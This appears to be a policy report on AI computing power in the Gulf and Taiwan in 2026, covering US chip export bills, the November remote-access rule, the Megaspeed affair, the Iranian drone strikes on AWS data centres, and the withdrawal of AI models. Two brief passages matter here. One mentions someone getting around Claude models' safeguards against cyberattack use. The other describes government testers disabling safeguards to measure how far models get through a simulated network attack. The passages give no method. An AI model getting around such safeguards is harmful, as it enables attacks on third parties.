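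The alternative that Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer would take time. They estimate that bringing a data centre into service takes 42 months in Germany and 40 in South Korea. A company that wants power in 2028 cannot wait for those countries to reform their grids. Finland and Canada are more realistic rivals to the UAE because both did well in the model, but Trump's remarks about the Finnish data centre suggest that he would object to building in a democratic ally too.

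### The bills in Congress

Congress has worked on three chip export bills in 2026. They are mainly about China and would leave most decisions on Gulf licences to the Commerce Department.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Blackwell generation includes the B200 and GB300. Exporters already face a presumption of denial when they apply to sell these chips to China, so the bill would mainly prevent the president from relaxing that policy. It would make little difference to the number of chips available for the Gulf, because China was not receiving Blackwell chips legally.

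The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would have required a way to verify the location of exported chips. This requirement would probably affect the Gulf more than the other two bills would, since it could apply to chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. It would add some cost and technical work for Nvidia and its customers, but it could also help G42 and Humain, because officials who can check where the chips are have less reason to refuse further shipments.

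The MATCH Act would ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to countries of concern and pressure American allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. This matters most to equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML and has no direct effect on where companies build data centres.

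Supporters decided to attach all three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Chow (2026) reported the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress has passed the bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that might fail alone have a good chance of passing as part of it. Opponents wanted to keep the chip measures out. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the bill should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

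The campaign gained strength in November after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Hancock reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the bills, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for chip controls in the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed.

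The negotiated text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. It includes language from all three acts, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider it on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Techkoll cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was expected to pass the controls within days, but also mentions fears that linking the bill to a temporary year-end budget could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

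## Can Chinese companies use American chips in third countries?

Chinese companies can still use American AI chips outside China, but since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a US licence to serve them on a large scale. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in most foreign data centres, even though their own subsidiaries needed a licence to buy the same chips. Most public evidence of large rentals and smuggling is about South-East Asia, and very little is about the Gulf.

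### What was legal, and when

A Chinese company might buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, get diverted chips, or rent computing power from someone else's data centre. US law has treated these routes differently.

| Route | October 2022 to mid-November 2023 | Mid-November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign subsidiary buys advanced chips | Generally legal without a licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
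| Someone diverts chips to China | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | Generally legal | Generally legal | Supplier needs a licence above 12 million TPP |

Some buyers and uses faced restrictions throughout, including companies on the Entity List (a US trade blacklist) and certain military projects.

The rule on subsidiaries took effect on 17 November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule later moved it to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it had not, according to Crowell & Moring. An exporter that sold H100s to a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary in December 2025 without a licence would therefore have broken the rules, even if it believed the requirement had lapsed.

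BIS's guidance allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the EAR.

Renting was legal because of how BIS defined an export. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia sends it data and receives results, but the chip does not move. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power this way fell outside the EAR, and repeated that view in 2014.

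One aim of the AI Diffusion Rule was to limit China's use of offshore data centres, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over access to chips through the internet or cloud services (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill still needed the Senate's approval when Mondaq, a publisher of law-firm articles, described it.

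### How much computing power is involved?

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP), would slightly exceed what Washington approved for G42 in November 2025.

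Court cases show smaller amounts, but they involve specific shipments. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that a network had sent or tried to send to China. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over a much larger alleged scheme, in which about $2.5 billion of servers were sold to a company in South-East Asia. At $50,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment, those servers would hold around 50,000 chips. The charges do not prove that all of them reached China.

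Less information is available about renting. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an early example in which the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That is enough chips to train a useful model, but far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

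The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. That is plausible, since renting was legal and avoided the risk of smuggling. But when BIS announced the November rule, it did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

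Purchases by foreign subsidiaries are the hardest to measure. The confusion of 2025 and 2026 may have led exporters to make sales without the required licence, but no reliable public total exists.

### What did Megaspeed do with its chips?

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, is the best-known case, and it could involve any of the three routes. It began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A headline displayed beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive.

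At $50,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips and $7 billion would buy 140,000. Both numbers are at least twice the 70,000 that Washington approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025. But the dollar figures come from press reports, and a purchase by Megaspeed does not show where the chips went or who used them.

The US government has been investigating who owns Megaspeed and whether it smuggled chips into China. Ownership matters because if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, exporters needed a licence from November 2023 to sell it advanced chips, wherever it installed them. If the parent was not Chinese and the chips stayed in South-East Asia, Megaspeed could generally have rented them to Chinese customers until November 2026. Sending the chips to China without permission would have been diversion.

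Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reviewed public documents and found no criminal charges against the company.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The same applies to customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

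The limit is equivalent to:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

A data centre could provide 757 H100s and stay just under the limit. With GB300s it could provide exactly 200, which is less than three racks of 72. At the site power per chip for Humain and Foxconn, 200 GB300s would draw between 540 and 620 kilowatts, or about 0.3% of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase.

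The limit is stricter for customers renting the newer GB300s than for those renting H100s, because the GB300's official TPP is based on its 4-bit performance. At 8 bits, an allowance of 200 GB300s can do about a third less work than one of 757 H100s.

The rule leaves Chinese companies room to train small models or run finished ones, but a single site with 757 H100s could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari explains. Each H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster of 757 would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, and the largest models need far more operations than that.

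#### Linked sites and later customers

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources and work as a whole. If a company provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 in Malaysia, each site is below the limit, but together they provide 12.7 million TPP, so the exporter needs a licence if the sites are linked.

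Providers also need to know whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on computing power for Chinese "companies", and the plural suggests that three customers using 300 H100s each would together exceed it. The firm considers the details of aggregation worth raising in the public consultation, which is open until 19 January 2027. A cautious provider would count all its Chinese customers together for now.

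The rule can also apply after the chips are installed. Suppose a data centre in Riyadh buys 1,000 GB300s for Saudi banks and a Chinese company takes over 300 of them a year later. The site would then exceed the limit, and a later transfer of those chips for this use would need a licence, even if the company holding them was not part of the original sale.

Exporters normally don't need a licence for some foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. BIS removed that exception here, so a foreign-made server containing an American chip is still subject to the rule.

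#### Existing Chinese customers

Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

That wording probably reflects uncertainty about BIS's legal powers. BIS can deny a data centre more chips, but in earlier opinions it treated the rental of computing power as outside export law. A provider that needs new chips every year has a strong reason to comply anyway, but one that doesn't plan to expand has less reason to, unless the government also adds it to the Entity List.

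In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of some past rentals, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore have to defend contracts they thought were legal. BIS did exempt commercial recommendation systems and gave qualifying shipments already in transit 30 days of protection.

The new requirement appears not to cover chips in American data centres, because it applies to exports and later transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap. Without it, a Chinese company could face tighter limits when renting chips in Riyadh than in Virginia.

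### New licences for five countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries pose "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It will review applications case by case. Exporters do not need a licence to supply companies headquartered in the United States, but they must file monthly reports on those shipments.

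This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Microsoft can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs BIS to approve its chips. American companies may be easier for US regulators to supervise, but their subsidiaries can also have Chinese customers. The separate limit on large rentals by Chinese customers still applies.

A Singaporean company now faces a stricter process than G42. BIS lets G42 import GB300s without a licence until April 2027 as long as approved companies use them, but the Singaporean company needs a licence even if all its customers are local banks. To get its approval, G42 had to accept American security conditions, which BIS may consider a better safeguard than Singapore's general record.

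According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, Entity List designations and new licence requirements, so host governments have a reason to investigate local companies themselves.

### Serving a Chinese customer from the Gulf or Taiwan

The November rule applies worldwide, in addition to the existing rules for each country. The table compares four providers that want to order GB300s and rent them to a Chinese company.

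| Provider | 100 chips for the customer (6 million TPP) | 300 chips for the customer (18 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| G42 in Abu Dhabi | Licence needed unless BIS has approved the customer | Licence needed |
| Humain in Riyadh | Licence needed; its conditions may forbid the rental | Licence needed that allows this use |
| A Singaporean company in Singapore | Licence needed for the chips | Licence needed that also allows this use |
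| A Taiwanese company in Taiwan | No licence needed | Licence needed |

G42's exemption applies only if BIS has approved every end user, even when G42 stays below 12 million TPP, and Chinese companies are not on the public list. G42 therefore has to check each customer before it orders chips without a licence, even for a small rental. If it has already installed the chips, it also has to consider the conditions of its approval and whether its Chinese customers together exceed the limit at linked sites.

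Humain's position is less clear because its licence conditions are secret. The US government has said that its Gulf deals cover remote access and customer checks, and those terms may be stricter than the general limit. A promise to stay below 200 GB300s would not protect Humain if its licence barred Chinese customers altogether.

A Taiwanese provider has more freedom. Visionbay.ai, the Foxconn subsidiary in Kaohsiung, has about 2,100 B300s. If these have roughly the same TPP as GB300s, it could rent about a tenth of them to Chinese companies before reaching the limit. In Foxconn's planned centre with 10,000 GB300s, the share would be only 2%. Taiwanese law or a company's own policy might still prevent such rentals.

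In all these cases, the provider needs to check more than the customer's address. Johnson reports that BIS expects "robust due diligence" covering direct and indirect ownership or control. A start-up that has moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore is especially hard to classify, because the provider has to judge whether the move was genuine and who controls the company now.

### Why is the evidence mostly from South-East Asia?

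The November 2026 Entity List decision named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and none in the Gulf. Four of the five countries with new licence requirements are in South-East Asia. The largest criminal allegations described above and the reported Blackwell rental also concern South-East Asia.

There is no comparable public case of large-scale diversion from the Gulf, and no public evidence of a Chinese company renting a large cluster there. But a source told Reuters in January 2025 that smugglers had moved AI chips to China through the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. The report gave no quantities for the UAE, so it supports concern about the country but is of little use for judging how much smuggling takes place there.

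One reason for the difference is that South-East Asia received more chips under looser rules. Until November 2026, companies there that weren't Chinese-owned generally needed no licence for the chips. Exports to the Gulf had required a licence since late 2023, and G42 and Humain didn't get their first approvals until November 2025, so the Gulf had fewer advanced chips to smuggle or rent.

For the same reason, the lack of cases is weak evidence of how well the new Gulf safeguards work. They have barely been in use, and the operators do not publish their customer lists. Chinese cloud companies also have data centres in the Gulf and could have bought some advanced chips for them before the rules changed in 2023. Outsiders can't know how many chips those sites contain without an inventory.

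American officials once worried mainly about G42's Chinese suppliers and investments. As the Abu Dhabi campus fills up, it will be more useful to know who rents its chips and whether US inspectors can verify this. A large site with a few well-known American tenants should be easier to monitor than dozens of small companies reselling computing power.

### The Megaspeed affair and American policy

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the investigation didn't cause a political crisis until November 2026. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, according to Bot Mutiny. But BIS didn't put the company on the Entity List for another 17 months.

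Members of Congress asked why Megaspeed was still not on the list. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days.

BIS released its remote access rule less than a week after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea, because the Commerce Department had been working on the rule for some time. The Treasury and the National Security Council took over the drafting, which suggests other officials had lost patience with Commerce.

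Nvidia reinstated Huang after President Trump assured the board that Huang's return posed no threat to national security. Hours later, on 23 November, BIS still tightened the controls by announcing that it would add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

The listing requires a licence for all goods under the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim to have proved that any took place. The list also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will defend itself by all legal means.

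Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. The listing lacked a footnote that BIS often uses to cover foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that its existing rules cover such chips. BIS has the better argument on advanced chips, because the November rule kept BIS's worldwide authority over them. Exporters also now need a licence to send those chips to non-American companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. McGuire's concern may matter more for other foreign-made technology.

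### Can Washington enforce the rules?

BIS has few staff abroad to enforce a worldwide control. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security found that BIS had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. There is also one in the UAE, where there will be far fewer sites to inspect if most of the country's chips are on the Abu Dhabi campus. More inspectors would help, particularly in countries with many small data centres.

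Commerce agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, so a lack of staff does not fully explain the delay in listing the company. Trump later said that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China. If that was the reason, more inspectors would not have sped up the listing.

On-site checks are also better at finding missing chips than at finding unauthorised customers. An inspector can count servers and compare their serial numbers with sales records. Even if all the chips are there, they could be running a Chinese company's software under a contract with an intermediary. To find that out, the inspector needs the customer records and a way to check who is behind each company.

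#### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check on chips between visits. In one version, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its secure reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths of a second, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Dubai could pass this test with a server in Abu Dhabi, but would fail if it were moved to Shanghai.

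The defence bill before Congress in December 2026 includes language from the Chip Security Act, which was originally written to require some form of location verification. Verification would make large-scale smuggling riskier and might help Gulf buyers show that their chips are still on site. It would not detect remote access, because a rented chip stays where its owner installed it.

#### Checking who uses it

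Ansari argues that export controls assume regulators can check who uses chips after a sale, but do not provide a way to do it. Cloud companies' billing records are an obvious place to start because they already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Checks on customers' identities should be possible soon, but no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere, so regulators would have to combine records from several companies to know the total.

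Software can also distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites tests with cooperating cloud providers in which it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to hide what they are doing. It also does not identify a customer's nationality.

Measuring computation inside the chip could eventually provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Even if work had started in April 2026, regulators could not rely on them until the early 2030s. For the November rule, regulators will have to depend mainly on company records, inspections and intelligence.

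#### Objections from industry

Data centre companies bear much of the cost because they must investigate who owns their customers, track computing power across linked sites and may have to separate Chinese customers from others. Large cloud companies can spread this work over many customers, but a small provider might find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a connection to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a wide range of industries.

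The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argued that earlier bills on remote access would probably limit foreign adversaries' work on military technology and AI, but could also slow innovation in the United States. American chip companies lose potential customers when Chinese companies cannot rent their chips, though this probably costs them little while chips are scarce.

Washington's sales policy makes enforcement harder too. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to license some H200s for China. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that this creates ambiguity. An inspector who finds an H200 in Shanghai can no longer assume that someone smuggled it, and has to trace that chip back to its licence.

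## What could cut these countries off from their computing power?

The United States could stop new chips from reaching the Gulf, give orders to the American companies that run data centres there, or withdraw the best AI models. Iran has already damaged data centres in the region with drones. Taiwan needs less American approval, but it depends on imported fuel and undersea cables. The table shows who or what could interrupt each part of the system at three sites.

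| | Abu Dhabi campus | Humain's Saudi sites | Nano4 in Tainan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Washington, since G42's approval runs only to April 2027 | Washington, through licences | Washington, but only in special cases |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, which must obey US law | Humain, sometimes with American partners | A Taiwanese state research centre |
| AI models | OpenAI or Washington | The developer or Washington, except for Humain's own ALLaM | Nobody, for models already downloaded |
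| Building, power and cables | Iranian missiles and drones | Iranian missiles and drones | Earthquakes or a Chinese blockade |

### New chips and spare parts

Chips already in a data centre would keep working if Washington stopped approving new ones, but the owner would gradually fall behind competitors who could still buy them. Suppose a Gulf company has 100,000 chips and 5% of them fail each year. Without replacements, it would have about 86,000 after three years. If the largest clusters elsewhere doubled their computing power every year, they would grow eightfold in that time. A site that once matched them would then have about a tenth of their computing power, mostly because of their growth rather than its own chip failures.

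Repairs may need American permission too. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies, BIS expressly allowed data centre operators to keep servicing chips they already had, which suggests it thinks it could forbid this. A host could store spare chips, but it would need approval to import them, and they would lose value in storage.

G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. That would probably make its chip supply safer, but it would give Washington more authority over the company.

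### Who runs the data centre, and under whose law?

Under what international lawyers call the territorial principle, a data centre operator has to obey the government of the country where the building stands. An American operator in Abu Dhabi answers to both the UAE and Washington. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, according to Richardson and colleagues. If Microsoft runs an Emirati ministry's cloud, American law still applies to the data even when it is stored in the UAE.

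Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 projects outside the United States to measure how common foreign operators are. In mid-2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked news reports, government announcements and industry publications by hand. The sample includes both planned and working sites.

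The researchers recorded whether each project was public, private or mixed, and who operated it. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied equipment or money. They then sorted the operators by where they were headquartered.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
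| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The researchers put the total foreign-operated share of investment at 53%, but this includes Chinese companies' data centres inside China. Without those, the share is about 49%.

American companies are even more prominent among suppliers, owners and funders. With these roles included, they took part in projects worth 93% of the AI investment. The review's researchers noted the number of GPUs where they could find it, but published no breakdown by the designer's nationality. They report only that every AI project with known GPUs used American designs.

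They also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim legal authority over. About 54% is on American soil, and if American companies run 48% of the rest, the total is:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

This figure is rough because it uses spending as a measure of computing power. It also counts every project with an unknown operator as not run by an American company. The sample may be skewed too, because a search for "sovereign" projects is less likely to find ordinary commercial data centres.

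A government may have a legal claim over an operator without being able to make it shut down a foreign site, and the researchers did not test whether governments could do this. Their data predate the big Gulf deals but fit what is known about Taiwan, where the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

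### Could Washington withdraw the AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The order also covered foreigners working in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Officials reportedly acted after someone found a way around the safeguards against using the models for cyberattacks.

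The department relaxed the order on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Users abroad regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it stopped some businesses in the middle of their work, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy.

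This order's licence requirement depended on the user's nationality, so hosting a data centre would not have protected anyone from it. An Emirati official would have lost access to Fable whether it ran on a server in Abu Dhabi or in Virginia.

The order also used export law in a new way, since officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. They published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. An executive order in the same month set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, so Washington could also hold back a future model before other countries begin to use it.

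A state with plenty of chips may therefore lack the best models. Leading American developers keep their weights secret, and training an equivalent model takes expert staff and a lot of money as well as hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, is a more realistic safeguard. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5,600 gigabytes, the combined memory of about 40 H200s. Taiwan's Nano4 has 1,760 H200s, so it could run many copies, and no foreign government could switch them off.

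Such a model may be weaker, though. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The test covered only one kind of work, and the testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Countries that had downloaded the old ones could still use them, but would fall further behind as newer models appeared elsewhere.

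### The Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

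At first AWS said only that "objects" had struck a building and caused a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By 3 March it had confirmed that the objects were drones and warned of a long recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). In a statement quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water used to put out fires had caused further damage.

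About 60 AWS services failed, disrupting banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Cloud companies try to prevent such failures by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another. AWS had three zones in the UAE, and the attack disabled two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the wider disruption to simultaneous damage at several sites.

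If each of two sites has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. A second site is therefore good protection against faulty equipment, but not against an enemy who can attack both sites in one night.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or surviving copies. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that data held only in Bahrain was also lost, because the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand. AWS had initially mentioned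 only one damaged facility in Bahrain, so the rest of the damage either came later or took time to emerge.

The danger continued in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google that month (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

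A ceasefire collapsed in July, and on the 21st Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and Amazon's status page showed no change in service, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). But the status page is weak evidence against the claim, because it might not change if a missile hit a site that was already out of service.

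Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. American operators make it easier for the UAE to get chips, but they may also make its data centres more attractive targets. Using local operators would not have removed the danger, because Iran also attacked Gulf states for hosting American forces.

#### Power, water and cables

An enemy could also stop a data centre without hitting it. Most of the UAE's electricity comes from gas, and a strike on a power station or a main transmission line could shut down a large campus once its backup power ran out. A site that cools by evaporation also needs water to keep running. Desalination provides 42% of the UAE's drinking water, and Syed and colleagues point out that more cooling can require more desalination, which takes more energy.

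Undersea cables, some of which run through the Strait of Hormuz, matter most for selling computing power abroad. If they failed, a data centre could still serve local users, but foreign customers might have slow connections or none. For a site whose main tenants serve users abroad, that could be almost as damaging as a power cut.

### How builders and investors reacted

The war changed the Emirati plans more than it slowed them. Builders are continuing with the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus and adding some protection against air attack. Besides spreading the later phases across the country, officials are considering underground data centres, and may put the most sensitive systems, including military ones, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their signals. Nobody has published a cost estimate for these changes.

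Spreading out the sites makes it harder to destroy them all, but it also makes them less useful for training one very large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly during training. Customers who only run finished models would lose much less from having the sites spread out.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain said in September that it was still on schedule despite the war, according to the newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah*. Aramco's purchase of a stake in Humain is weak evidence of investors' confidence, because the state owns Aramco and has political reasons to keep building. Private investors are freer to go elsewhere. Amazon has said it is replacing the damaged equipment, but by mid-September it had not given a date for restoring its services.

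Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had long advertised themselves as safe havens. Higher insurance and construction costs could last well beyond the fighting, particularly for projects that still need lenders.

### Taiwan's physical risks

China could cut off Taiwan's fuel with a naval blockade, without attacking any data centres. Taiwan imports about 95% of its energy. It gets more than 40% of its electricity from gas and stores less than two weeks' supply, so a blockade could soon force the government to ration power. Coal stocks would last longer.

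Data centres use little enough electricity that the government could give them priority. The 15 megawatts available at the Tainan cloud centre are less than 0.04% of Taiwan's peak demand. Running the centre on diesel would be harder. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, it would burn about 90,000 litres a day at full power, or 2.7 million litres a month. In a blockade, hospitals, water pumps and the armed forces would need the same fuel.

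Broken undersea cables are a more familiar problem. In February 2023 the two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands broke within a week of each other, and residents had very limited internet access for almost two months. If the same happened to the main island's international cables, people in Taipei could lose access to AI models running abroad but could still use one running in Tainan. Satellites could carry urgent messages but would have far too little capacity to replace the cables. Keeping access to AI when cables break is one of the best reasons for Taiwan to host AI systems at home, even if an American company designed every chip.

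Earthquakes usually cause shorter interruptions. After the powerful April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had most of its chipmaking equipment running again within days. A data centre built to resist earthquakes should do at least as well if the power and network connections survive.

A backup in another Taiwanese city protects against an earthquake or a fire, but much less against a blockade. The backup rules MODA announced for its scheme do not require copies abroad. Ukraine moved important government data to foreign cloud services after Russia's invasion in 2022. Taiwan could do something similar, but that would preserve only its records. To keep its AI services running, the government would also have to reserve chips abroad, under another country's laws.

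A blockade of Taiwan would also affect the Gulf. It could stop TSMC's exports, and Humain and G42 would then be unable to get the chips the US has allowed them to buy.

### Does hosting make a country more independent?

A country that hosts its own computers has some advantages over one that rents everything from abroad. Its courts can enforce local data law at the site. If its contracts and laws allow, the government can demand that hospitals or ministries get priority in a shortage. Local engineers learn to run large clusters, a skill they could later use with another supplier's chips.

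However, a law that forbids copies of data abroad would make data loss more likely. The AWS customers who lost their data had kept it in a single place. A government may therefore have to choose between keeping sensitive data in the country and protecting it from loss.

Hosting also gives a country leverage. If OpenAI served much of the Middle East from Abu Dhabi, shutting down the site would hurt an American company and its customers. The US government would therefore have more reason to settle a dispute with the UAE than with a country that only rented a few thousand chips. This leverage would be weaker if OpenAI could easily move the work elsewhere, and strongest while computing power was scarce.

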